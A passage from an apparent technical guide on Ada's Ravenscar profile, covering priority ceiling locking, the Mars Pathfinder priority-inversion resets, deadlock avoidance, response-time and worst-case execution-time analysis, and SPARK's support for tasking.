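With an ordinary lock, the attitude task waits 12 milliseconds, which is longer than its 10-millisecond period. It waits 2 milliseconds for the logger, which has to finish so that the data is consistent, and 10 for the planner. With ceiling locking, the attitude task waits 2 milliseconds, however many medium-priority tasks there are.

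Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, analyzed the same pattern of three tasks. They considered a simpler remedy, banning all preemption while a task uses shared data, but judged it suitable only for very short operations because it also delays urgent tasks that never use the data. Ceiling locking delays fewer tasks, but the planner in the table still waits for the logger from 2 to 3 milliseconds. Goodenough and Sha (1988), in *The Priority Ceiling Protocol*, describe this kind of delay as a tradeoff that holds up a medium-priority task to spare a high-priority one.

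### The Mars Pathfinder resets

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on July 4, 1997. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) reports that a few days later, soon after the spacecraft began to collect weather data, its computer started resetting itself. Jones's account was second-hand, and Reeves, who led the flight software team, soon replied with his own in *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997).

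Pathfinder had one processor, which ran the commercial operating system VxWorks. Eight times a second, the spacecraft exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection. A distribution task then passed the new data to the tasks that needed it. Later in the same cycle, a scheduling task, which had the highest priority in the application, set up the next exchange. It also checked that the distribution task had finished. If it had not, the computer reset.

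Most tasks received their data through shared memory with two buffers, but the weather task received messages through a VxWorks mechanism that used a lock internally. The weather task also had a much lower priority than the distribution task. On Mars, medium-priority tasks preempted the weather task while it held this lock. The distribution task then tried to send new weather data and had to wait for the same lock. The medium-priority tasks kept the processor busy until the scheduling task woke up, found the distribution task unfinished and declared an error.

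A reset did not destroy the data already collected, but it ended the activities commanded from Earth, and the rest of the day's work had to wait until the next day. The team repeated those activities in a laboratory with tracing software switched on and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours.

The engineers fixed the problem with priority inheritance rather than ceilings. Under priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. VxWorks already offered this option, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default in this mechanism to improve performance. The setting was global, so changing it affected every lock of the same kind, and the team analyzed and tested the effects before sending the patch to Mars.

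The engineers had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it. It occurred only when the weather task was receiving data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. Data rates on Mars were higher than expected, and Reeves acknowledged that the team had not tested that case before launch.

### What happens during a call

Ada distinguishes a task's base priority from its active priority. The base priority is the one in the task's declaration, which Ravenscar keeps constant. The active priority is the one the scheduler uses at a given moment. The programmer sets an object's ceiling in its declaration:

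```ada
protected Readings with Priority => 20 is
   procedure Put (R : in Reading);
   function Latest return Reading;
private
   Current : Reading;
end Readings;
```

Under the rules in AdaCore's *Priority Ceiling Locking*, a call to `Readings` proceeds as follows:

1. The run-time system compares the caller's active priority with the ceiling. If the caller's priority is higher, the call raises `Program_Error`.
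2. The caller's active priority rises to 20.
3. The caller executes the operation. Only a task with an active priority above 20 can preempt it.
4. The caller leaves the object and returns to its previous priority. If a more urgent task has become ready in the meantime, that task now takes the processor.

If the programmer gives no ceiling, Ada uses the highest priority below the interrupt range. Every ordinary task can then call the object safely, but almost nothing can preempt a task while it uses the object. An object that contains an interrupt handler needs a ceiling in the interrupt range. While a task uses such an object, the processor blocks interrupts at or below the ceiling, so the handler cannot access half-updated data.

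On one processor, these steps need no separate lock. Burns and colleagues explain that the ceiling alone provides mutual exclusion if tasks cannot suspend themselves inside the object. Callers never queue for access, so engineers have no queuing time to calculate.

### Why a caller always finds the object free

While the logger is inside `Readings`, its active priority is 20. Every task that calls `Readings` has a priority of 20 or less, and preemption requires a higher priority, so none of them can preempt the logger. A task with priority 25 can preempt it, but that task does not use `Readings`. When that task finishes, the logger resumes before any other task of priority 20, because Ada puts a preempted task at the head of the queue for its priority. The logger also cannot suspend itself until it leaves `Readings`.

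No other user of `Readings` can therefore run while the logger is inside, so the object is always free when a task calls it. A lock deadlock requires a circle of tasks that each wait for a lock, and under ceiling locking no task ever waits for one.

The argument also has to cover nested calls, in which a task enters a second object before it leaves the first. The radio and the log could call each other:

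```ada
protected body Log is
   procedure Save (M : in Message) is
   begin
      Store (M);
      Radio.Count_Saved;
   end Save;
   ...

protected body Radio is
   procedure Send (M : in Message) is
   begin
      Transmit (M);
      Log.Count_Sent;
   end Send;
   ...
```

With ordinary locks this code can deadlock. The logger, with priority 5, calls `Log.Save`. Just before it reaches the nested call, a command handler with priority 14 preempts it and calls `Radio.Send`. The handler now holds the radio and needs the log, while the logger holds the log and needs the radio. Priority inheritance raises the logger's priority to 14, but the deadlock remains because the handler still holds the radio. Sha and colleagues use an example of this form to show that inheritance alone does not prevent deadlock.

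With ceiling locking, both objects have a ceiling of at least 14, because the handler uses both. When the logger enters `Log`, its priority rises to at least 14, and the handler cannot start until the logger has left both objects.

The ceiling check in step 1 uses the caller's active priority, which restricts how programmers can nest calls. A task inside `Log` runs at the ceiling of `Log`, so it can call `Radio` only if `Radio` has an equal or higher ceiling. `Radio` also calls `Log`, so the two ceilings must be equal. If `Log` had a ceiling of 14 and `Radio` a ceiling of 20, `Radio.Send` would raise `Program_Error` at its nested call to `Log`. Since nested calls never lead to a lower ceiling, a task runs at or above the ceilings of all the objects it is inside. None of their other users can preempt it, so the argument for one object holds for any number.

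AdaCore excludes one case from the guarantee, in which a task needs an object that it already holds. This would happen to a task in `Log.Save` if `Radio.Count_Saved` called back into `Log`. Goodenough and Sha make the equivalent exception for a task that calls itself. Ada classifies the call back into `Log` as potentially blocking, so it raises `Program_Error` under Ravenscar's `Detect_Blocking` policy.

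### At most one delay per release

A lower-priority task can still delay the attitude task, but only once per release and only before the attitude task starts running. The lower-priority task must already be inside an object with a ceiling of 20 or more when the attitude task becomes ready. Only one task can be in that position at a time, because its raised priority prevents other lower-priority tasks from running while it is inside the object.

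When the lower-priority task leaves the object, its priority drops and the attitude task starts. No lower-priority task can then run until the attitude task suspends itself at the end of its release, so none can enter an object that the attitude task may need. Baker (1991), in *Stack-Based Scheduling of Realtime Processes*, proved this result for a closely related policy, assuming one processor and jobs that never suspend voluntarily.

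When calls are nested, a task may have to wait until the outermost operation whose ceiling is at least the task's own priority finishes. Suppose the logger spends 3 milliseconds in an object with a ceiling of 10, including 1 millisecond in a nested call to an object with a ceiling of 20. The attitude task waits at most 1 millisecond, because it can preempt the logger as soon as the nested call ends. The route planner, with priority 10, may have to wait the full 3 milliseconds.

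Plain priority inheritance gives a weaker bound than ceiling locking. If n lower-priority tasks use m different locks, a task may have to wait for up to min(m, n) critical sections (stretches of code that hold a lock). With four locks, three lower-priority tasks and critical sections of 2 milliseconds, the wait can reach 6 milliseconds, compared with at most 2 milliseconds under ceiling locking. A traditional way to prevent deadlock in operating systems is to make all programs acquire locks in the same order, but Baker points out that a job may then still have to wait for every lower-priority job in turn.

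The single remaining delay is the blocking term in the response-time formulas. A task is limited to one such delay per release only if it doesn't suspend itself partway through its work. While the radar task waits for its sweep to finish, lower-priority tasks can enter other objects, and one of them may delay it again when it resumes.

### When the argument holds

The argument assumes a single processor. Raising a task's priority keeps other tasks from running on its processor, but a task on another core could call the same object at the same time.

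The ceilings must also be high enough. If a ceiling is too low, the check in step 1 raises an exception, which prevents deadlock. But the check happens only when a task makes the call, so testing can miss a wrong ceiling on a rarely used object unless a tool checks it in advance. A ceiling that is too high is safe but can cause unnecessary delays. If `Readings` had a ceiling of 25, a task with priority 25 that never used it might have to wait for the logger.

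Finally, a task must not suspend itself inside a protected object. If the logger waited there for a disk, it would give up the processor with the data half updated. The attitude task could then run and call the object. If the run-time system relied on priorities alone, nothing would keep the task out. If it used a real lock, the task would have to wait, and deadlock would again be possible. Engineers must themselves check calls to the operating system and to code in other languages, because `Detect_Blocking` is not required to cover them.

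An operation must also finish. If a protected procedure with a ceiling of 20 loops forever, it stops every task with a priority of 20 or less, even though no task is waiting for a lock.

### Where the policy came from

Sha and colleagues credit Lampson and Redell with the first discussion of priority inversion. Lampson and Redell wrote about monitors, an older construct similar to protected objects, and suggested running a monitor at a higher priority than any task that calls it. Ada's rule is close to that suggestion.

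Under the priority ceiling protocol of Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, by contrast, a task that takes a lock keeps its own priority until it blocks a more urgent task, whose priority it then inherits. To prevent deadlock, the protocol sometimes makes a task wait for a free lock. Florida State University's *Priorities and Mutual Exclusion* states that a task gets a free lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. In the radio example, the command handler would preempt the logger and request the free radio lock. The handler would have to wait because its priority is not higher than the log's ceiling of 14. The logger would inherit priority 14, finish with both objects and release them.

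Goodenough and Sha adapted the protocol to the first version of Ada, which had no protected objects. They represented each lock by a server task that accepted calls in an endless loop, and they prohibited timed calls and conditions on the server's entries. Their version needed small changes to Ada's scheduling rules. One result was that at most one task could wait on an entry, a limit that Ravenscar later imposed directly.

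Baker's stack resource policy checks for conflicts earlier, before a job starts. A job may preempt another only if its preemption level, a fixed rank similar to a priority, is higher than the current ceilings of all resources. Once started, it gets every resource it requests without waiting. This reduces the number of switches between jobs and lets them share one stack, which saves memory. However, a job may have to wait for a resource it won't need until later. Ada's ceiling locking has much the same effect on one processor, but it raises the priority of the task that holds the resource instead of testing the task that is about to start.

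The original protocol is more complex to implement, but it lets a task suspend itself while holding a lock. *Priority Ceiling Protocol in Ada* argues that this makes the protocol more suitable for some real-time applications.

Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, who wrote the 1990 paper, were present when a speaker told the Pathfinder story at a 1997 conference. Jones reported that they stood at the end of the talk and the audience cheered them.

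### Circular waits for signals

Burns and colleagues write that Ravenscar's locking policy assures the absence of deadlocks. In that passage deadlock means that tasks block each other permanently because of circular ownership of shared resources. Elsewhere in the guide they use the word more broadly, for a state in which all tasks are waiting and none is left to release them. Ceiling locking does not prevent this second kind of deadlock when the tasks are waiting for signals:

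```ada
Plan_Ready, Fix_Ready : Suspension_Object;   --  both start as False

task body Navigator is
begin
   loop
      Suspend_Until_True (Plan_Ready);
      Update_Fix;
      Set_True (Fix_Ready);
   end loop;
end Navigator;

task body Planner is
begin
   loop
      Suspend_Until_True (Fix_Ready);
      Update_Plan;
      Set_True (Plan_Ready);
   end loop;
end Planner;
```

`Navigator` and `Planner` each wait for a signal that only the other sends. Neither task is inside a protected object, so ceilings have no effect. The code follows all of Ravenscar's rules and raises no exception, because only one task waits on each suspension object. Other tasks continue to run, so the program may appear to work. Protected entries can cause the same problem, because a task waiting at a closed barrier is outside the object.

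AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile* contains an example with the same structure. Two tasks use two suspension objects to avoid entering a region of code at the same time, and each task waits before it signals the other. AdaCore's proof tool verifies that only one task can wait on each object. But neither task ever enters the region unless other code sends the first signal.

In the navigation program, a single call to `Set_True (Plan_Ready)` during start-up solves the problem, and the two tasks then take turns. The fault can return in a less obvious form if a programmer decides that `Navigator` should signal only when the aircraft has moved:

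```ada
if Moved then
   Set_True (Fix_Ready);
end if;
```

The first time a helicopter hovers, `Navigator` skips the signal and goes back to waiting for `Plan_Ready`, while `Planner` is still waiting for `Fix_Ready`. Every test flight without a hover would succeed. Timing analysis would not find the fault either, because it calculates how long a task takes after its release, and neither task is released.

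An engineer can look for possible circular waits by drawing an arrow from each task to every task whose signals it waits for. Ravenscar's fixed set of tasks makes this diagram practical. If the arrows form no circle, the program cannot have a circular wait for signals. A circle is only a warning, since the corrected program's diagram has one too.

A model checker can settle the question by searching every state that a model of the program can reach. The search is short for the original code. Whichever task runs first stops at its wait, then the other stops too, and neither can continue because both signals are False. For the version with `Moved`, the tool must try both values, and it finds the fault when `Moved` is False. Burns and colleagues note that these tools produce a counterexample for every failed check, so the engineer would see the steps that lead to the circular wait. However,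 the result applies only to the model, and checking a model that left out the `if` statement would not reveal the fault.

A program can also detect the problem while it runs. A periodic task could check that a counter in `Planner` keeps increasing, much as Pathfinder's scheduling task checked each cycle that the distribution task had finished.

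## Calculating whether every task meets its deadline

Ceiling locking limits how long a lower-priority task can delay a more urgent one. To find out whether the urgent task meets its deadline, an engineer adds up that delay, the task's own execution time, and the time that higher-priority tasks can take from it. Ravenscar's rules make most of these figures easy to obtain. Execution time is harder because it depends mainly on sequential code, which the profile hardly restricts.

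### Periods, deadlines and priorities

The analysis describes each task by four numbers:

- T is the period or, for a sporadic task, the minimum separation between releases.
- D is the deadline, the time allowed from a release to its completion.
- C is the worst-case execution time of one release.
- B is the longest time that a lower-priority task can block the task.

Burns and colleagues describe a task with (T, D, C) = (30, 20, 2.73), in milliseconds. The task starts at most once every 30 milliseconds (T), must finish within 20 (D) and needs up to 2.73 milliseconds of processor time (C). The simple form of the analysis requires D ≤ T, so that each run ends before the next begins.

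Engineers usually assign priorities by the deadline-monotonic rule, which gives tasks with shorter deadlines higher priorities. The guide's extended example has an interrupt-driven task that starts at most once every 5 seconds but must finish within 100 milliseconds. It gets a higher priority than a periodic task that runs every second with a deadline of 500 milliseconds. If each task's deadline equals its period, the rule ranks tasks by period and is called rate-monotonic.

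For independent tasks with D ≤ T, if any fixed priority order meets every deadline, deadline-monotonic order does too. Lecture slides by Burns and Wellings (2001) prove this by swapping tasks with adjacent priorities. Suppose every deadline is met under an order that places a task with a longer deadline directly above one with a shorter deadline. After the two are swapped, the task that moves up suffers less interference, so it still meets its deadline. The task that moves down now finishes no later than the other one did before the swap, because each runs only once in that interval and the tasks above them have not changed. It therefore finishes within the shorter deadline, and so within its own. Repeating such swaps produces deadline-monotonic order without causing a missed deadline.

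### The utilization bound

A task's utilization is C/T, the fraction of the processor it needs. A set of tasks that needs more than 100% in total cannot be schedulable, but a set that needs less may still miss deadlines. In 1973, Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, proved that n tasks with rate-monotonic priorities always meet their deadlines if

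C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

The limit on processor utilization is 100% for one task, 83% for two and 78% for three, and it approaches 69% as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that tasks are periodic, do not interact, and have deadlines equal to their periods.

Two tasks with (T, C) = (100, 41) and (141, 59) show why the limit is below 100%. If both start at time 0, the faster task runs until 41 and the slower one from 41 to 100. The faster task then runs again until 141, the slower task's deadline. If either task needed any more time, the slower one would miss that deadline, although together they use only 83% of the processor in the long run. Apart from rounding, this is the least favorable pair of tasks. If the longer period is a multiple of the shorter one, two tasks can use the whole processor.

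The test is therefore sufficient but not necessary. A set that passes is schedulable, but a set that fails may be too. Burns and Wellings give two sets that fail. The tasks (30, 10), (40, 10) and (50, 12) use 82% of the processor, and the task with the longest period misses its deadline. The tasks (20, 5), (40, 10) and (80, 40) use 100%, yet all meet their deadlines. The 2017 guide by Burns and colleagues mistakenly calls the test "necessary but not sufficient", although the sentences that follow explain it correctly. *HeRTA* (Slomka and Sadeghi, 2020) makes the same mistake. A reader who took this wording literally would reject the second set and would not accept a pass as proof that a set is schedulable.

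Utilization is also a poor guide when deadlines are shorter than periods. Two tasks whose deadlines equal their execution times cannot both be schedulable, however rarely they run, because one has to wait if they start together. *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling* (Audsley, Burns and colleagues, 1993) uses this case to argue for calculating response times instead.

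### The response-time equation

Let R be a task's response time. In that time the processor has to complete the task's own work and any blocking, plus all the work of higher-priority tasks that start in the meantime. A task with period Tⱼ can start at most ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For task i this gives

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Bᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ,

where the sum covers every task j with a higher priority than task i. The task meets its deadline if Rᵢ ≤ Dᵢ. The equation allows for the worst alignment, in which all the higher-priority tasks start at the same moment as task i. Liu and Layland showed that shifting a higher-priority task's first release back to that moment can lengthen task i's delay but never shorten it.

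R appears on both sides of the equation, so the engineer solves it by iteration. The engineer starts with R = C, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the result as the new R. When two successive values are equal, that value is the response time. The values never decrease, so if one exceeds the deadline, the task is not schedulable and the calculation can stop.

The task set that uses the whole processor is a good test. Its tasks are attitude, navigation and planner. Times are in milliseconds, and each task's deadline equals its period.

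| Task | T | C | Utilization | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 20 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| Navigation | 40 | 10 | 25% | 15 |
| Planner | 80 | 40 | 50% | 80 |

No task can preempt the attitude task, so its response time is 5. The navigation task starts from R = 10, during which the attitude task runs once, so the next value is 10 + 5 = 15. The attitude task still runs only once in 15 milliseconds, so 15 is the answer. The planner takes longer to settle:

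| R | Attitude releases | Navigation releases | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 40 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 60 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 40 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 75 |
| 75 | 4 | 2 | 40 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 80 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 40 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 80 |

In the actual schedule, the planner runs from 15 to 20, 25 to 40, 55 to 60 and 65 to 80 milliseconds. It runs for 40 milliseconds in total and finishes exactly at its deadline.

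Suppose the planner spends 2 of its 40 milliseconds in a protected object that the attitude task also uses. The object's ceiling is then at least the attitude task's priority, so the planner can block both faster tasks. With B = 2, the attitude task's response time rises to 7 and the navigation task's to 17. The planner's response time stays at 80 because there is no lower-priority task to block it.

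If the planner needs 41 milliseconds instead of 40, the iteration gives 41, 76 and 81, then stops because 81 is past the deadline. In the real schedule, the planner finishes at 96, not 81, because it still has 1 millisecond of work left at time 80, when the other two tasks start again and run for 15 milliseconds.

For periodic tasks that can all start together and never block one another, the calculation is exact. If a set of tasks fails, some task will miss its deadline whenever the tasks take their full worst-case execution times, C. With blocking, a set can fail even though every task would meet its deadline, because the worst blocking and the worst interference may never occur together. An engineer can also check deadlines with a model checker.

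The equation needs a correction when a task can start late. In an example from Audsley and colleagues, a high-priority task needs 3 units every 12, and a lower-priority task needs 6 units and has a deadline of 10. The basic equation gives the lower-priority task a response time of 9. But suppose the high-priority task sometimes waits up to 4 units for a message. If one release starts 4 units late and the next starts on time, they are only 8 units apart, and both can preempt the lower-priority task. Its response time is then 12, so it misses its deadline. The corrected equation replaces R/Tⱼ with (R + Jⱼ)/Tⱼ, where Jⱼ is the longest such delay for task j, called its release jitter. A scheduler that checks for waiting tasks only at regular clock ticks also causes jitter.

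### Where the inputs come from

Each input depends on different Ravenscar rules, and some also depend on facts that no rule can supply.

| Input | Rules that help | What the engineer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The higher-priority tasks | `No_Task_Hierarchy`, `No_Task_Allocators`, `No_Dynamic_Priorities` | Nothing |
| T of a periodic task | `No_Relative_Delay` | Whether the task follows the standard pattern |
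| T of a sporadic task | `Max_Protected_Entries`, `Max_Entry_Queue_Length`, `No_Requeue_Statements` | How close together the events can come |
| D | None | What the application requires |
| B | `Ceiling_Locking`, `Detect_Blocking`, `No_Local_Protected_Objects`, `No_Protected_Type_Allocators` | How long the protected operations take |
| C | `Simple_Barriers`, `Max_Protected_Entries`, `Max_Entry_Queue_Length` | How long the task's own code takes |

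The rules listed for C limit only the work that the run-time system may do at the end of a protected operation. The equation uses execution times for the task's own work, for blocking and for interference, so an error in an execution time can affect the result through any of the three.

In their extended example, Burns and colleagues list a period, deadline and priority for every task but leave the columns for execution time and response time empty. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Probabilistic Safe WCET Ranges of Real-Time Systems at Design Stages*, found a similar problem at LuxSpace, a satellite company. Early in a project, before the code or hardware existed, its engineers could specify the other task parameters quite precisely but could give only ranges for execution times. They relied on experience with similar tasks and checked total utilization against a limit such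 as 69%.

A small error in a task's execution time can cause a missed deadline. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a medium-priority task takes 3 time units instead of 2. The extra unit lets another release of a high-priority task run before the lowest-priority task, which then finishes 5 units after its release instead of 2 and misses its deadline of 3.

### Calculating the worst-case execution time

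Engineers obtain C by static analysis, by measurement or by a combination of the two. Static analysis calculates an upper bound from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, describe three steps:

1. Find the largest number of times each part of the program can run, which requires a limit for every loop.
2. Calculate the longest time that each basic block can take on the given processor. A basic block is a sequence of instructions that always runs from its beginning to its end.
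3. Find the most expensive path through the program that respects the loop limits.

A program usually has far too many paths to try one by one. The tool instead treats the number of times the program takes each branch as an unknown and uses integer linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the counts that give the largest total time.

The result can be far higher than the program's real execution time. Suppose a loop runs 100 times and contains an `if` statement with one branch that takes 10 cycles and another that takes 50. If the slower branch runs only in the first iteration, the branches take 50 + 99 × 10 = 1,040 cycles in total. A tool without this information counts 50 cycles for every iteration, which gives 100 × 50 = 5,000.

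A loop without a limit, like the one in the earlier `Navigator` task, makes the whole calculation impossible. A programmer can give that loop a limit:

```ada
for Step in 1 .. 12 loop
   exit when Error <= Tolerance;
   Refine (Estimate, Error);
end loop;
```

The loop now ends after at most 12 steps, but the estimate may still be too inaccurate, and the program has to deal with that case.

Programmers often have to supply loop limits by hand, and a wrong limit makes the result wrong. *CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a compiler plugin for C and C++ that tries to find these limits automatically and rejects any real-time function with a loop it cannot bound. It found limits for 142 of the 220 loops in a standard benchmark collection, and 131 of those matched the benchmarks' own annotations exactly. A programmer would have to supply limits for the other 78 loops, and the plugin would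 use them without checking them. The programmer must also supply some facts about hardware, such as the most bytes a serial port can hold.

The plugin counts operations in abstract units, which must still be converted to times. Its results can also be very pessimistic. For a recursive merge sort, the plugin assumes that each of 511 calls merges the entire array, even though most calls handle only a small part of it. Some of its loop limits are valid only if no other thread or interrupt handler changes certain variables while the function runs, so a data race could invalidate the calculated execution time as well as the data.

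### Caches and the processor model

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions or data. On the ESP32-C6, one of the two microcontrollers that Hölscher and colleagues support, most arithmetic instructions take 1 cycle, but fetching an instruction that is not in the cache takes about 347. The analysis therefore has to determine what the cache contains at each point in the program. LLTA counts a fetch as fast only if it can prove that the instruction is in the cache on every path to that point. It treats the first iteration of a loop separately from the later ones because the first often loads the instructions that the others reuse.

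When a higher-priority task preempts another, it can push the interrupted task's instructions out of the cache, so the interrupted task runs more slowly when it resumes. An execution time calculated for the task alone does not include this delay, so the engineer must add an allowance for each preemption. On a multicore processor, tasks on other cores can also slow a task down by competing for memory.

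Hölscher and colleagues limited their tool to processors simple enough to analyze without modeling how successive instructions overlap. Even so, they had to measure instruction execution times and work out undocumented cache behavior by experiment, and they do not claim that the resulting models are correct. An error in a model would silently affect every result. The commercial analyzer aiT covers more complex processors, but it is closed source and priced for the certification market.

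### How far the bounds exceed measured times

Hölscher and colleagues compared LLTA's bounds with measurements of the same programs on real hardware, using a standard collection of small benchmarks. These are some of the results for the ESP32-C6, in processor cycles:

| Benchmark | Longest measured time | Calculated bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an array (duff) | 846 | 951 | 1.1 |
| Matrix multiplication (matmult) | 99,815 | 143,211 | 1.4 |
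| Checksum (crc) | 28,280 | 61,521 | 2.2 |
| Data compression (compress) | 4,811 | 195,207 | 41 |
| Quicksort (qsort-exam) | 3,232 | 1,185,475 | 367 |

LLTA reported sound bounds for 36 benchmarks on this processor, and none was below the measured time. The median bound was about 2.1 times the measurement. At the chip's 160 MHz, the quicksort benchmark took 20 microseconds, but its bound was 7.4 milliseconds. A task that called it every 10 milliseconds would need 74% of the processor reserved for the call, but the call would normally use 0.2%.

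Some of the larger ratios may reflect an easy input more than a pessimistic bound, because each benchmark ran five times on a single input, which need not be the worst one. The time a quicksort takes, for example, depends heavily on the initial order of its data.

On the other microcontroller, an MSP430, LLTA flagged eight results as unsound because the programs used library routines that it could not analyze. Five of the eight were below the measured times. In one case, LLTA calculated 527,119 cycles, but the program took almost 945 million. Without the warning, a developer could have relied on that figure and wrongly concluded that a task would meet its deadline.

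Overestimates waste processor capacity and make systems more expensive, according to *ESBMC (2026)*, a survey of the software verification tool of that name. Burns and Wellings note that the worst case for a sporadic task is often considerably higher than the average. They suggest a compromise for programs that mix hard and soft deadlines. All tasks should be schedulable with average execution times and arrival rates, and those with hard deadlines must also be schedulable with worst-case execution times and arrival rates for every task, including those with soft deadlines.

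### Measuring execution times

The alternative is to run the code many times and add a safety margin to the longest times measured. This needs no model of the processor, but the test runs may miss the slowest path or the least favorable cache contents. The estimate can therefore be too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026), which describes a radar system that estimates people's postures, shows how timing estimates depend on the method used. The system's designers took the time that 99.9% of runs stayed within and added 5%. They then checked this figure with extreme value theory, which uses the slowest observed runs to estimate even rarer ones. From 10,000 runs in each configuration, they estimated that the time only one run in a million would exceed was 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above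 the figure with the 5% margin. The paper proposes a margin of about 8% for stricter uses and describes its timing guarantee as probabilistic, not as a proof.

A task that runs every 10 milliseconds reaches a million releases in less than three hours, so a one-in-a-million event is not especially rare for a real-time task. The estimate also assumes that later runs resemble the measured ones, which may be false if the system meets conditions the tests left out, as Pathfinder did on Mars.

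### The cost of the run-time system

The basic equation leaves out the time each release takes to switch tasks and manage the queue of delayed tasks. In practice, this overhead makes a set of tasks unschedulable if their computation alone uses the entire processor. If it adds 0.1 milliseconds to each release in the worked example, the planner needs 40.1 + 4 × 5.1 + 2 × 10.1 = 80.7 milliseconds and misses its deadline.

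Ada requires compiler vendors to document some of these costs, including the overhead of protected objects and the precision of `delay until`. Burns and colleagues note that the list omits switches between tasks and operations on the delay queue, both of which may take longer in a program with more tasks. Engineers need figures for these costs from the vendor, or a way to measure or calculate them. Ravenscar makes this easier because it fixes the number of tasks. Interrupt handlers need their own terms in the equation, based on how long each one takes and how often its interrupt can occur.

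### When an execution time is too low

If a task runs longer than its C, a different task may miss its deadline. Suppose the attitude task in the worked example takes 6 milliseconds instead of 5, just once. It still finishes well within its deadline of 20. The navigation task finishes at 16 at the latest, but the planner, which had no time to spare, misses its deadline. A program with spare capacity would recover, but here the planner never catches up because the three tasks leave no idle time. Even if all later releases take exactly their C, the planner still has 1 millisecond of work left at every deadline and finishes 16 milliseconds late each time.

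Lower-priority tasks are the most exposed to this kind of error, so designers sometimes give a critical task a higher priority than its deadline justifies. If navigation were the most critical task in the example, designers could put it above attitude. Navigation's response time would fall to 10, and an overrun in the attitude task could no longer delay it. The attitude task's response time would rise to 15, still within its deadline, and the planner's would stay at 80.

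An overrun can also delay more urgent tasks if it happens inside a protected object. If the planner's shared operation took 20 milliseconds instead of 2, the attitude task's response time could reach 25 milliseconds, past its 20-millisecond deadline. Changing the tasks' priority order would not help, because the planner runs at the object's ceiling priority during the operation.

Because Ravenscar excludes execution-time timers, a program cannot react the moment a task has used up its C. A task can compare the clock with its deadline when it finishes, but this detects a missed deadline only after the fact. A high-priority task could detect an overrun sooner by checking the measured execution times of other tasks at regular intervals. Ravenscar forbids it to abort the overrunning task or lower that task's priority, but it could set a flag that the task checks from time to time, or reset the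 computer. The guarantee therefore depends on having a reliable C before the program runs.

### When events come too close together

A wrong minimum separation has similar effects. Suppose the 40-millisecond task in the worked example is a command handler instead of the navigation task, and commands arrive every 20 milliseconds. The handler's response time is still 15 milliseconds, so it handles every command before the next arrives. But in every 80 milliseconds the handler now uses 40 and the attitude task 20, which leaves the planner only 20 of the 40 it needs. The planner completes only half of its releases and keeps falling further behind.

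The delay at the end of the standard sporadic pattern prevents this. With a separation of 40 milliseconds, the handler uses no more processor time than was assumed in the analysis, and the planner meets its deadlines.

That delay does not limit the interrupts themselves. If an interrupt handler takes 0.05 milliseconds and runs 100 times a second, it uses 0.5% of the processor's time. If a faulty radio sends 10,000 interrupts a second, the handler uses half of the processor's time, at a priority above every ordinary task. To prevent this, the handler could switch off the radio's interrupt when it occurs too often, or the designers could limit the rate in hardware.

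## Checking a program for data races and forbidden waits with SPARK

SPARK is a subset of Ada that leaves out features preventing formal proof and adds contracts, which state in the source code what each part of a program must do. Its tool, GNATprove, checks a program against SPARK's rules and the program's contracts without running it.

GNATprove looks for data races, which Ravenscar does not require anyone to detect, and for violations that the profile leaves to run-time checks.

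### From no tasks to RavenSPARK

Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings produced the first version of SPARK, based on Ada 83, at the University of Southampton. The original report on the language, reprinted in Altran Praxis' *SPARK* (2011), excluded tasks because they had no proper formal definition. It advised against using them in safety-critical systems because they could interact in extremely complex ways and there was no calculus for reasoning about them. It also argued that tools must be able to find every violation of the language's rules before execution, because a run-time error in such a system can be as dangerous as any other malfunction.

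Ravenscar made tasking simple enough to reconsider including it in SPARK. Dobbing, who helped design both the profile and its support in SPARK, described the profile as an opportunity to add concurrency to the language, which had excluded it because of weaknesses in Ada's tasking model. But the profile did not meet SPARK's standard by itself. In a paper that Chapman announced in *ANN* (2003), Amey and Dobbing called it unfortunate that a profile for critical systems left some behavior to the implementation and still allowed run-time errors.

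Praxis Critical Systems released a version of its SPARK tool that supported Ravenscar in March 2003. The extended language, RavenSPARK, relied on annotations written as specially marked comments. Programmers had to label every task and every shared object, and list the objects that each subprogram (Ada's term for a procedure or function) might wait on.

AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2015) announced the release that brought Ravenscar support to the current generation of SPARK. GNATprove now works out much of what RavenSPARK programmers wrote by hand. For example, NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of the company's published process for using SPARK, notes that the tool can infer from a subprogram's body whether it might wait. SPARK also accepts some programs that RavenSPARK prohibited, such as those with arrays of tasks. Trojanek's *Verifying Tasking in Extended, Relaxed Style* (2016) reported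 that GNATprove also supported AdaCore's extended profile, the forerunner of Jorvik. GNATprove now supports both Ravenscar and Jorvik.

### Flow analysis and proof

AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* divides the tool's work into flow analysis and proof. Flow analysis traces which variables each part of the program reads and writes. For concurrency, it also traces which tasks can call which operations. For proof, GNATprove turns a question about the program, such as whether a divisor is always nonzero, into a logical formula called a verification condition. Automatic theorem provers then try to show that the formula is always true.

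AdaCore's *Tasks and Synchronization* sets out the main concurrency rules:

| Rule | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Tasks share only synchronized objects | Flow analysis |
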